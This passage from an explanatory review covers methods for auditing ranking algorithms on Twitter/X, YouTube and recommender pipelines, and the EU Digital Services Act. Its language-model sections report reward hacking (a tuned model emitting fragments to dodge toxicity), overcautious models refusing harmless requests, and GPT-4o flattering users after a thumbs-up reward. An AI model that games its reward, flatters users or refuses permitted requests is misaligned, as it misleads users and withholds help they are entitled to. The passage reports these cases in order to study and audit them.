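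The table shows average answers for the two timelines. Participants rated emotions from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). The last column gives each effect in standard deviations of participants' average answers for their newest-first tweets.

| Measure | Newest first | Ranked | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
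| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed showed about 36% more hostile tweets, or three more in every hundred tweets. The rise in authors' anger is the largest effect in the table, though it was only about a fifth of a step on the scale. Among political tweets alone, the rise was 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets also made readers feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own.

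The last two rows bear most directly on what users want. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so ranking by engagement worked passably for most subjects, but for politics it did worse than an unranked timeline. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. For political tweets, then, users' revealed preferences differed from their stated ones.

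The gap is modest. On a scale where "yes" is 1, "indifferent" is 0 and "no" is −1, an average of 0.47 means that participants still wanted many more of the ranked political tweets than they rejected. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they answered a page of questions about each tweet, which few people do when reading a timeline. But the researchers got similar results when GPT-4 judged the tweets' tone and politics in place of the participants. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* describes an experiment on Bluesky in which engagement ranking also amplified emotional and toxic posts.

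### A timeline made of wanted tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues used the participants' answers to simulate a different ranking. For each person, they ordered the roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see tweets like them, broke ties at random and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this timeline was happier and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan, and it contained fewer hostile tweets.

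The simulated timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's timeline. The two timelines did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

The researchers had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them. People might welcome civil tweets from political opponents if the pool contained more of them. A second version of the simulation broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. That version no longer depends on users' preferences alone, because the researchers chose to break ties by hostility. This choice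 had a good deal of influence because the question had only three possible answers, which made ties common.

The wording of a question about preferences also matters. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but felt their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service again. Asking participants what they want to be shown on Twitter doesn't make clear which kind of preference they should report.

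### Personal values and the "For You" feed

Asking people about one tweet at a time may miss what matters to them more generally. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) instead asked participants about their values. They used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that guide people's lives across situations. The theory arranges 19 values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. It sorts them into four groups: conservation (which includes tradition and security), openness to change, self-enhancement (the pursuit of one's own status and success), and self-transcendence (which includes caring for others and protecting nature).

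The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each participant's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their ranked "For You" feed. A language model labelled the values expressed in the posts. The researchers then used regression to estimate how the values in a followed account's post related to the post's chance of appearing in "For You".

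Posts expressing conservation values had the largest advantage (coefficient 0.133), followed by those expressing openness to change (0.034). Posts expressing self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence (−0.054) were at a disadvantage. Among individual values, conformity to rules gained the most and caring lost the most.

To compare these results with what users cared about, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. Suppose a user ranks four values in the order caring, nature, security, tradition, and a feed amplifies them in the order security, tradition, caring, nature. Each value is two places out, which gives

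1 − 6 × (2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = −0.6

The average correlation between users' values and the posts of accounts they followed was 0.302, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation between their values and what "For You" amplified was −0.150, so the ranking had a weak tendency to favour posts expressing values the user cared less about. The table splits the results by party.

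| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What "For You" amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What "For You" amplified, in a repeat study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| What users believed it amplified | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| Posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the pattern. People like and repost what they agree with, but Democrats in particular also reply to posts that offend them. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. An angry reply would then bring more such posts, which would provoke more replies.

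The evidence for this loop is thin. Only 6.8% of the recorded interactions were replies, and the researchers had value labels for 961 interactions by 149 people, so the last row of the table probably rests on about 65 replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data. The party gap could also arise without any loop. If X ranks posts about tradition and security higher for everyone, and Republicans care more about those things, its ranking will suit Republicans better.

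Stanford HAI's news article about the study, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the table show the opposite. X has nevertheless given the explanation some support. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the model predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", meaning posts designed to anger people. He wrote that X had since multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Facebook's 2018 formula similarly favoured friends.

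A ranking that learns from behaviour can align with people's values. *On the Same Page?* (Doting, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested four standard recommendation methods on reviews from the book site Goodreads. The recommended books had a weak positive alignment with users' values, and adding those values to the models increased it. This contrasts with the findings on X, possibly because people seldom choose a whole book in order to argue with it.

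But the two studies measured values so differently that the contrast may mean little. Doting inferred readers' values from the words in their reviews, using a dictionary that links more than a thousand English words to Schwartz's values, and applied the same dictionary to the book descriptions. Someone who reads family sagas will write about families in reviews, and the next saga's description will mention families too. Some alignment would therefore appear even if the dictionary recorded only what people read about. Epstein and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people for their values directly, but they still needed labels for the posts.

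### Who decides what a post expresses

To label posts by the values they express, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 people to rate 30 posts each. This gave 32,370 sets of ratings for 5,211 posts from real X feeds, typically from about six people per post. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition. They disagreed about humility, which some saw in the post's reminder not to judge others too quickly and others hardly saw.

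Across the collection, people agreed little with one another and even less with an off-the-shelf GPT model. The researchers treated the disagreement as real, reasoning that two people can reasonably read the same post differently, rather than following the usual practice of taking the majority's answer as correct. They trained a language model on the ratings and adjusted its predictions to each person using a few of that person's own answers. The resulting labels had a rank correlation with a person's judgement that was 66% higher than that of other people's labels and 28% higher than that of the majority's answer. The audit of X used this method.

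Random labelling errors would probably weaken the audit's correlations, so the true misalignment could be stronger than the measured −0.150. Consistent errors are more dangerous because they can produce a false finding. For example, a model might label a post as expressing security because it discusses crime, even though the post mocks people for worrying about crime. If such posts attract replies, the audit will show X amplifying security when X is actually amplifying mockery of it. An auditor can look for this by checking labels separately for sarcastic and hostile posts, and by testing whether the result holds with a different labeller.

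Asking participants whether they want a tweet requires no such labels, since they are the authority on the answer. But their answers alone don't show what the ranking favours. Someone still has to work out what the unwanted tweets have in common, such as being angry, partisan or all by the same person.

### Is the feed just a record of its users?

Defenders of a ranking can argue that it shows people what their own behaviour has trained it to show. The paired design answers only part of that argument. It removes the effect of whom people follow, but a user may still prefer the angriest posts from those accounts and have no way of asking for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues therefore asked participants about each tweet. If the ranking had found political tweets that people wanted but could not request, participants should have rated them higher than the newest ones.

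The defence is rather stronger for the rest of the timeline, since users slightly preferred what the ranking chose there. It is also relevant to party bias. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same timelines in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, matching 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Right-leaning accounts gained more from the ranking than left-leaning accounts, whichever party the participant supported. But the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Twitter had verified it, and whether Elon Musk, the site's owner, had replied to it or shared its posts. The analysis is correlational, but it suggests that the ranking rewarded a style of posting that was more common on the right at the time.

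Showing that a formula learned from users' behaviour to reward agitation weakens a charge of political bias, but the formula still assumes that agitation is a sign that people want more. The finding explains where that assumption came from, and defends it only if the behaviour is good evidence of what users want.

### Is newest-first a fair baseline?

A newest-first feed has its own value assumptions. It favours accounts that post often and people who post just before the reader opens the app. If a user follows a news agency that posts 18 times a day and a friend who posts twice, newest-first gives the friend 10% of the feed. In a ranking that gives them half each, the friend's amplification relative to newest-first is 400% and the agency's is about −44%, yet the user may much prefer that ranking.

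The baseline isn't free of the ranking's influence either. People follow accounts that the ranked feed introduced to them, and authors learn to write what it promotes. Both effects make the two feeds more alike, so a paired audit may underestimate the ranking's effect over the years. A paired audit also has no baseline for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) studied such posts with automated test accounts in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* and estimated that they make up about half of X's "For You" feed. The audit of personal values left them out of its measure of amplification, so that measure covers only the part of the feed that users helped choose.

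These are good reasons not to treat an amplification of zero as the ideal. KGI's policy report *Better Feeds: Algorithms That Put People First* (2025) calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones a false choice, because better designs exist. But a baseline can be useful without being ideal, and newest-first was a timeline that Twitter users could switch to. Auditors can rely on it less by adding other comparisons, such as the simulated timeline of wanted tweets. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) compares engagement feeds with feeds ranked by the values users choose, and finds that they differ substantially.

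### Did anyone intend it?

None of these audits can show that someone at Twitter meant to spread anger or favour a party. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan compares social media to traffic, where adding a road can slow everyone down even though nobody planned it. Users, authors and designers react to one another, and may produce results that none of them expected.

Even a lopsided pattern in a feed needs other evidence to show that someone intended it. In the matched sample of 376 people that Efstratiou and colleagues studied, Musk's account appeared in 94 newest-first timelines and 179 ranked ones. His was already the account that most participants followed, and his posts drew a lot of engagement, so a formula with no special rule for him might have produced some of that increase. During the same fortnight, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that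 Musk had created a special system to show people his tweets first. If that report is right, at least part of the increase was intended, but the evidence for that came from journalists rather than from the timelines.

An auditor can show that a ranking acts on a poor assumption without proving intent, though intent matters for deciding who is to blame and for knowing what to change. What a company knows also matters. Bier wrote that X had been "aware that angry replies were causing people to see more" of such content. If staff have noticed a side effect and can reduce it by changing one multiplier, leaving that multiplier alone is a choice. An auditor could not have learned from the paired feeds when X's staff noticed the effect or which multiplier was responsible.

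## Counterfactual tests and inferred objectives, 2022–2026

Comparing a ranked feed with a newest-first feed shows how ranking affects people with their current habits, but not how the system would respond if those habits changed, or what objective it optimises. Researchers have studied the response to changed habits by changing the system's inputs and observing its recommendations, and have tried to infer its objective from its behaviour.

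### Reachability and stability

Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* that recommendations alone are poor evidence about an algorithm. If an Instagram user sees only dog videos, the algorithm may have pigeonholed them, or they may have scrolled past everything else it offered. They write a recommendation as A(D, τ), where A is the algorithm, D is the data from all the users it learned from, and τ is this user's own history. To learn about A, an auditor has to change D or τ and see what A then recommends.

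Reachability measures what users can change for themselves. It is the highest probability of getting item k that a user could achieve by altering at most B entries in their own history:

reachability = max P(A(D′, τ′) = k)

Here τ′ is the altered history and D′ is the training data with that history in it. Stability concerns the influence of other people. The auditor leaves the user's history alone, changes the data of at most B other users, and measures how far the user's recommendation can move:

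instability = max d(A(D, τ), A(D′, τ))

The function d is a measure of the difference between two recommendations.

In the earlier example of the parking complaint and the holiday photograph, with a weight of 0.5 on likes and 4 on replies, the complaint scores 0.14 and the photograph 0.09. If the reader ignores the next five parking posts and the model lowers its reply prediction from 0.03 to 0.01, the complaint's score falls to 0.06 and the photograph comes first. The photograph is therefore reachable within five changes. If the prediction were still 0.03 after fifty ignored posts, ignoring such posts would not be a practical way for the reader to change the feed.

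The auditor makes value judgements here too. B reflects how much effort it is fair to expect of a user, and d reflects which changes matter. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that swapping one breed of dog for another might count as a small change and swapping a dog for a politician as a large one. Reachability describes the best case, in which the user finds the most effective changes, so they offer an average over random changes as an alternative. Perfect stability is not obviously desirable, because a system that learns from people with similar tastes has to respond when those people change.

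Akpinar and colleagues say that both measures need only black-box access, meaning the auditor doesn't have to see inside the algorithm. The auditor must still be able to run it on altered data. An outsider with a test account can change that account's history but can't delete other people's ratings and retrain the system, so measuring stability usually requires the company's help or a working copy of the system.

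Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, extended both measures over time, with a past and a future version of each. The past version measures what a user would see today if they had rated the last k recommendations differently. The future version measures what they could see after k more rounds, with the system responding to each new rating. For example, a feed of only cat videos reflects the user's choices if they could have had a more varied feed by rating some of those videos badly. The user lacks control over the feed, however, if they now turn to dog videos and it still offers only cats.

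An auditor with white-box access can calculate how a small change to each rating would alter the recommendations, and use those calculations to find the most effective change. With only black-box access, the auditor has to estimate these effects by changing ratings slightly and comparing the outputs. Sharma and colleagues tested both methods on a public dataset of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. The results agreed for stability, but the black-box search found less effective changes for reachability. An outside auditor may therefore underestimate how much control users have.

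Users who could change five rounds of ratings had more control over their recommendations than users who could change only one, but other people's changes over the same period could also affect them more. A simple model based on patterns of shared taste gave users more control over their own recommendations than a recurrent neural network did, but it also gave other users more influence over those recommendations.

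The paper concludes that random recommendations give users more control, but its experiments suggest the opposite. The best changes made some films about a thousand times as likely to appear when there was less randomness, but at most ten times as likely when there was more. A thousandfold increase is possible only for a film that started with a probability of 0.1% or less, so an auditor should report the probabilities as well as the ratios.

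### Bots with a real viewer's history

Auditors can test a live platform with automated accounts that follow a rule, such as always playing the next recommended video. If such an account ends up watching partisan videos, that doesn't show that the recommender steers people toward them, because a person with the same history might have chosen even more partisan videos.

For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues took 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from a panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans. Only 1.12% of the available histories were heavy in far-right videos, so the researchers deliberately chose 93 of these and 32 centrist ones.

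For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The second always took the top "up next" suggestion, the third picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and subtracted the rule-following bot's score from the real viewer's. They called the difference the viewer's preference.

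On average, all three ways of following YouTube's suggestions led to more moderate viewing than the real viewers' own paths. On a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, the basic gap estimated by regression was 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the random sidebar choice and 0.047 for the homepage. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos in a viewer's history. Viewers of mostly far-left content showed a similar pattern.

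A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations respond when a viewer's habits change. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. After about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked like that of a centrist viewer. The homepage became neutral on average in about the same time, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the homepage's change further but made no difference to the sidebar. This is in effect a test of future reachability on a deployed system, though the auditor still has to argue whether a delay of 30 videos is acceptable.

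Hosseinmardi and colleagues list several limits. The results apply only after 2019, when YouTube made changes that it credited with cutting viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. The panel left out phones, the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and every video from a channel got the same score. Calling the gap "preference" is also a problem, because the real viewers were using YouTube too, and YouTube had probably suggested some of what they watched, both before and during the recorded period. The comparison measures what happens if someone stops choosing and follows a rule, not what would happen without the recommender.

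The result also does not show what YouTube was aiming for. A system might steer heavy partisans towards moderate videos because its designers wanted that, or because it predicted that most people would enjoy those videos more. The researchers found no consistent effect on the videos' popularity, which counts against one simple explanation but leaves several others.

### Which component kept an item out

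Even an auditor who can rerun the whole system may struggle to say which part produced a recommendation. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a film-lover whose top ten recommendations do not include *Mary Poppins*. Nine retrieval routes, each using a different method, select up to 200 films. A fusion step merges the selections and keeps 200, and a ranking model orders those and displays ten. Seven routes select *Mary Poppins*, but the ranking model puts it 15th.

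Suppose the auditor suspects one of the two routes that never nominated *Mary Poppins*. Switching off that route alone changes nothing. If the auditor first switches off three other routes, the film is still missing, now because it has too little support to pass the fusion step. Switching off the suspected route as well removes its support for rival films, so *Mary Poppins* passes the fusion step and the ranking model puts it sixth.

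FunnelAudit counts a component as responsible if there is some set of other changes that leaves the result as it was, but after which changing this component reverses it. The degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + size of the smallest such set)

The suspected route needed three other changes, so its responsibility is 1/4. A component that reverses the result by itself scores 1.

The researchers applied this rule to 258,809 user-item pairs from records of film ratings, beauty products and online shopping. Depending on the data and the pipeline, between 4% and 16% of cases had at least one responsible component. Testing one component at a time found at most 7.45% of the responsible ones. In at least 89.8% of cases where an item was missing from the top ten, no combination of the permitted changes would have brought it in.

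One could object that a route that matters only after three others are removed is hardly responsible in the ordinary sense. The graded score partly addresses this objection, and average scores were low, between 0.15 and 0.27. A bigger limitation for an audit of values is that Li and colleagues examined only the retrieval routes and a rule for allocating places among them, in pipelines they had reconstructed from a public design. They reran the ranking model after each change but did not audit it.

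The method could cover a ranking weight if the auditor specified an alternative to it. FunnelAudit requires reviewers to fix such choices before they start, in what it calls an accountability contract. The two posts show how the choice of alternative can change the result. With a reply weight of 4, the parking complaint comes first. If the contract's alternative weight is 1, the photograph comes first instead, and the reply weight has a responsibility of 1. If the alternative is 2, the complaint still leads by 0.08 to 0.07, and an audit under a contract covering only the reply weight would find it not responsible.

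### Inferring a weight from an order

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which Pinterest used to choose its weights and which finds the behaviour that earns the most of a given reward. In a feed, the behaviour is the order of the posts, and the unknown reward is the ranking formula.

The complaint's place above the photograph shows only that a reply counts for more than three likes. This inference depends on the predicted probabilities, which are 0.04 for a like and 0.03 for a reply on the complaint, and 0.10 and 0.01 on the photograph. If the model had predicted a reply probability of 0.02 for the complaint, the same order would imply that a reply counts for more than six likes. If it had predicted 0.05, the threshold would be one and a half. Donated data can show how often people reply to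 such posts, but the formula uses a prediction for this specific reader, which the platform doesn't display.

An auditor who does know the predictions can keep narrowing the range by choosing what to compare. Suppose a wedding picture has a like probability of 0.20 and a reply probability of 0.01. If it appears above the complaint, a reply must be worth less than eight likes, so the ratio is between three and eight. Comparing the complaint with a picture that has a like probability of 0.14 and the same reply probability would then show whether the ratio is above or below five.

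### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why behaviour doesn't determine a reward, listed in the first three rows of the table. The last two rows add difficulties specific to feeds.

| Source of doubt | In the two-post feed | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A constant reward makes all behaviour equally good | If both weights are zero, any order will do | Assuming that the system has some reason for the order |
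| Rescaling a reward changes nothing | Weights of 0.5 and 2 give the same order as 1 and 4 | Nothing, but the ratio is what matters |
| The behaviour may be uninformative | The complaint comes first at any ratio above three | Posts chosen to separate the remaining ratios |
| The predictions are hidden | The threshold could be one and a half, three or six | Logs of the predictions |
| Other stages also affect the order | A rule about repeated authors may have moved the photograph down | Logs from each stage |

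Collecting more of the same data doesn't solve the problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that several rewards typically remain consistent with the behaviour even with unlimited data. Observing a million more readers with the same two posts and the same predictions would not help the auditor tell those rewards apart.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that usually choose the better option but with some randomness. They proved that an observer can recover such an agent's reward, up to a constant, by watching it pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, which set how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. An outsider can vary the environment to some extent by posting test content or building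 accounts with different histories, but only the company can change the discount factor.

The randomness makes choices more informative. If a system always puts the complaint first, the auditor learns only that its score is higher. If it puts the complaint first 60% of the time, the auditor also learns that the scores are close. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) adds that combining different kinds of evidence can rule out rewards that one kind alone would leave open. For a feed, an auditor might combine the order of posts with the results of a company's experiments.

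### No deployed recommender so far

Nobody appears to have used inverse reinforcement learning to recover the objective of a deployed recommender, though researchers have applied it to recommenders and similar systems for other purposes. In *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) treated the user as the agent, inferred what users wanted from their behaviour, and adjusted simulated systems to suit them. An audit would instead treat the system as the agent and infer its objective. Their method also assumes that what people do approximately reflects what they prefer. *Beyond Static LLM Policies* (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to train a recommender. One model was trained to distinguish the recommender's choices from an expert's, and the recommender was rewarded when that model classified its choices as the expert's.

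The main obstacle to auditing a real platform is how much the auditor can't see. A feed shows the selected items but not the hundreds of candidates ranked below them. The ranking formula may have hundreds of terms, and at YouTube or Pinterest the weights can change daily or with each request. An auditor who pools observations from several weeks may be fitting one formula to the output of many. On X, for example, the published reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5.0 in August 2026. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt X's ranking using the company's published weights instead of inferring them.

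Those published weights would make a good check on the method. A researcher could infer the ratio of the reply weight to the like weight from feeds alone, then compare the estimate with the published ratio.

### Language models trained on human ratings

Language models offer better conditions for inferring a reward. Companies commonly tune them in two steps. First, people compare pairs of answers, and the company trains a reward model to predict their choices. The company then tunes the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The reward model therefore contains the value assumption that raters' approval is a sign of a good answer.

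An auditor who has the model from both before and after tuning can put the same question to each of them thousands of times. If the tuning worked perfectly, then for any answer to a given question

reward = β × log(frequency after ÷ frequency before) + constant

β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a flattering answer becomes more common, going from 5% of replies to 20%, while a frank one falls from 10% to 5%. The flattering answer's frequency is multiplied by 4 and the frank one's by 0.5. The ratio between these is 8, so the flattering answer's reward is higher by β × log 8, or about 2.1β. The auditor still doesn't know β, so the scale remains open, and the constant differs from question to question. But the order and relative size of the rewards for answers to one question are no longer in doubt.

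Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so in practice auditors train a model to estimate the reward. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested one approach on small and medium-sized language models that they had tuned to avoid toxic language. A toxicity classifier had supplied the reward, so they could check the estimate against it. Their method compared pairs of replies, one from before tuning and one from after, and estimated weights on features of the text that would favour the later reply. It kept a range of plausible sets of weights rather than a single set, and narrowed the range over five rounds of data.

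The inferred reward scored the tuned model's reply higher in 75% of pairs for a model of about one billion parameters and in 77% for one of eight billion, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers used helpfulness as the hidden reward, the figure was about 73% for both sizes.

Bou and colleagues then used the inferred rewards to tune the original model again. The first-round estimate led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Later estimates reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, and the replies made sense. An inferred objective can describe existing behaviour fairly well and still produce quite different behaviour when a system is optimised for it.

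The researchers present the narrowing range of plausible rewards as evidence that their method reduces ambiguity. The range was much narrower after five rounds than after one, but accuracy on pairs went from 76.0% to 75.2%, so an auditor should not treat a narrow range as proof that the inferred reward is correct. The range was more useful as a warning. When the researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, disagreement among the plausible rewards identified the affected replies with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88. A toxicity score alone reached only 0.55 to 0.58, barely better than chance.

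In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to distinguish a tuned model's answer from four that the same model gave before tuning. They tested the method against five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of comparisons between answers. When the researchers tuned a new model on each inferred reward, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the original tuned model 46% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

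They also split the inferred reward into a sum of features, which makes it look more like a ranking formula. In a model that had learned to give overlong answers, they found 22 suspicious features, covering elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. In an overcautious model they found 19, covering refusals, hedging and stock phrases about safety. Penalising the suspicious features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

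An auditor can ask why hedging should earn credit, much as Facebook's staff asked why an angry face should, but someone has to decide that hedging is a fault. *IR3* bases that decision on roughly 100 to 500 examples that people have already marked as reward hacking, so the method can't find a kind of fault that nobody has thought of. Removing every hedge would also be a mistake, since a caveat that pads out a recipe may be essential in an answer about medicine. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the descriptions of the features, which adds a further layer of interpretation.

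Both tests show that the methods can recover a reward when researchers already know it and control the tuning, but not that an outsider could do the same with a commercial chatbot. Companies often sell access only to the finished model, so an outsider has no earlier version to compare it with.

### Thumbs-up as a reward

GPT-4o became the best-known case of approval failing as a proxy. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's version of the model on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed poor ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

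That May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Adding a new reward term can change which answer a system favours, even if the old term stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while a new reward based on thumbs ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has weight u, the flattering answer scores higher when 0.4 + 0.8u > 1.0 + 0.3u, or u > 1.2. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

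A thumbs-up is a deliberate act, so it avoids some of the problems of counting clicks or minutes. But it records how the user felt about an answer at the time, and a person told that their business plan is brilliant may not find out otherwise for months. An outsider with saved answers from before and after the update could have inferred that training had begun to reward agreement, but only OpenAI could say that the thumbs data had contributed.

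According to OpenAI, the update did well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went ahead because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision and said that such problems would be grounds for blocking a launch in future.

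## Risk assessments and audits required by law, 2022–2026

OpenAI voluntarily explained how thumbs-up ratings had affected ChatGPT, but European Union law requires the largest platforms to explain some of their choices. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube.

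### What the Act requires

| Article | What the platform must do | What an auditor of values can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Tell users the main parameters of its recommenders and why some matter more than others | Which signals the ranking uses, but not necessarily their weights |
| 34 and 35 | Assess the risks its service creates, every year and before launching critical new features, and take effective measures against them | Which harms the company considered and how serious it thought they were |
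| 37 | Pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance every year | Whether that organisation thinks the company has met its duties |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not profile the user | How the normal feed differs from one that ignores the user's history |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and to researchers whom the authorities have approved | How the system behaves with real users |

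Article 27 of the Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring platforms to disclose a value assumption, since they must give "the reasons for the relative importance" of their parameters. But they can give those reasons without numbers. A company that counts a reply as eight likes could write that replies matter more because they show that a post started a conversation. Users would learn that replies count more than likes, but not how much more. X has published ranking code, which the Act doesn't require.

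Article 34 covers four kinds of risk: illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to elections, public debate and public security; and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental wellbeing. Because of the last category, users' wellbeing is no longer a matter for the platform alone. Meßmer and Degeling point out that some kinds of risk are easier to check than others. An auditor can compare uploads with a database of known child abuse images, but academic disciplines define psychological wellbeing in different and sometimes contradictory ways.

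The Act also divides the checking among three groups, each with a different weakness. A platform's own staff have the best access but a stake in the result. Outside auditors see internal documents but are paid by the platform. Approved researchers are independent but are limited to the data they can get.

### From a harm to a measurement

The Act contained no instructions for auditing a recommender. Meßmer and Degeling, who worked at a Berlin think tank, feared "audit-washing", their term for companies using audits to make existing practices look legitimate. They proposed a four-step method: plan the audit, define risk scenarios, measure, and evaluate.

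In the planning step, the auditor studies one platform and decides whom to involve. For TikTok, the auditor would note that the company aims to increase daily users and the time they spend on the app, that its audience is young, and that the "For You" feed, the "Following" page and the search suggestions each have their own recommender. The people involved should include the engineers who built the feature, staff who research its risks, and representatives of those it might harm.

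The second step turns a vague risk into a claim that someone can test. "Harm to mental wellbeing" is too broad, so Meßmer and Degeling break it into parts:

- **Who is affected:** a young adult in a personal crisis
- **The harm:** far too much content that describes or shows self-harm
- **The part of the platform involved:** the recommender behind the main feed
- **The wider effect:** more mental health crises among young adults

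The auditor then has to choose measurements and state in advance how much self-harm content is too much, for example more than 5% of videos. An invented design for this scenario might use 40 test accounts registered to 18-year-olds. Half linger on videos about loneliness and half on videos about cooking, and the auditor counts the self-harm videos among the next 500 that each account receives. Suppose the average is 60 (12%) for the loneliness group and 5 (1%) for the cooking group. The feed has then responded to signs of distress by showing more self-harm content than the limit allows. If the loneliness group presses "not interested" on every self-harm video and still receives 45 (9%), the button reduces this content but leaves it above the limit.

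This design measures only exposure. Scripted accounts don't behave like people in a crisis, so the auditor might check the result against viewing histories donated by volunteers. Meßmer and Degeling stress that finding that certain content spreads doesn't prove that it affects people's mental health, so studying that effect needs a different method, such as repeated surveys of the same people. To find out whether the ranking objective is responsible for the exposure, the auditor would need the company to run the feed with a lower weight on viewing time and count again.

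In the last step, the auditor recommends changes and publishes a report detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test. Repeating the same scenario a year later shows whether the changes worked.

The method makes the auditor's own value judgements, such as the 5% limit, visible enough for anyone to object to. But it covers only harms, and only those that someone has thought of. A feed full of quarrels about parking that readers would rather not have seen probably wouldn't be on anyone's list of systemic risks, even though it rests on a mistaken assumption about what those readers want.

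### Night-time scrolling on TikTok and Instagram

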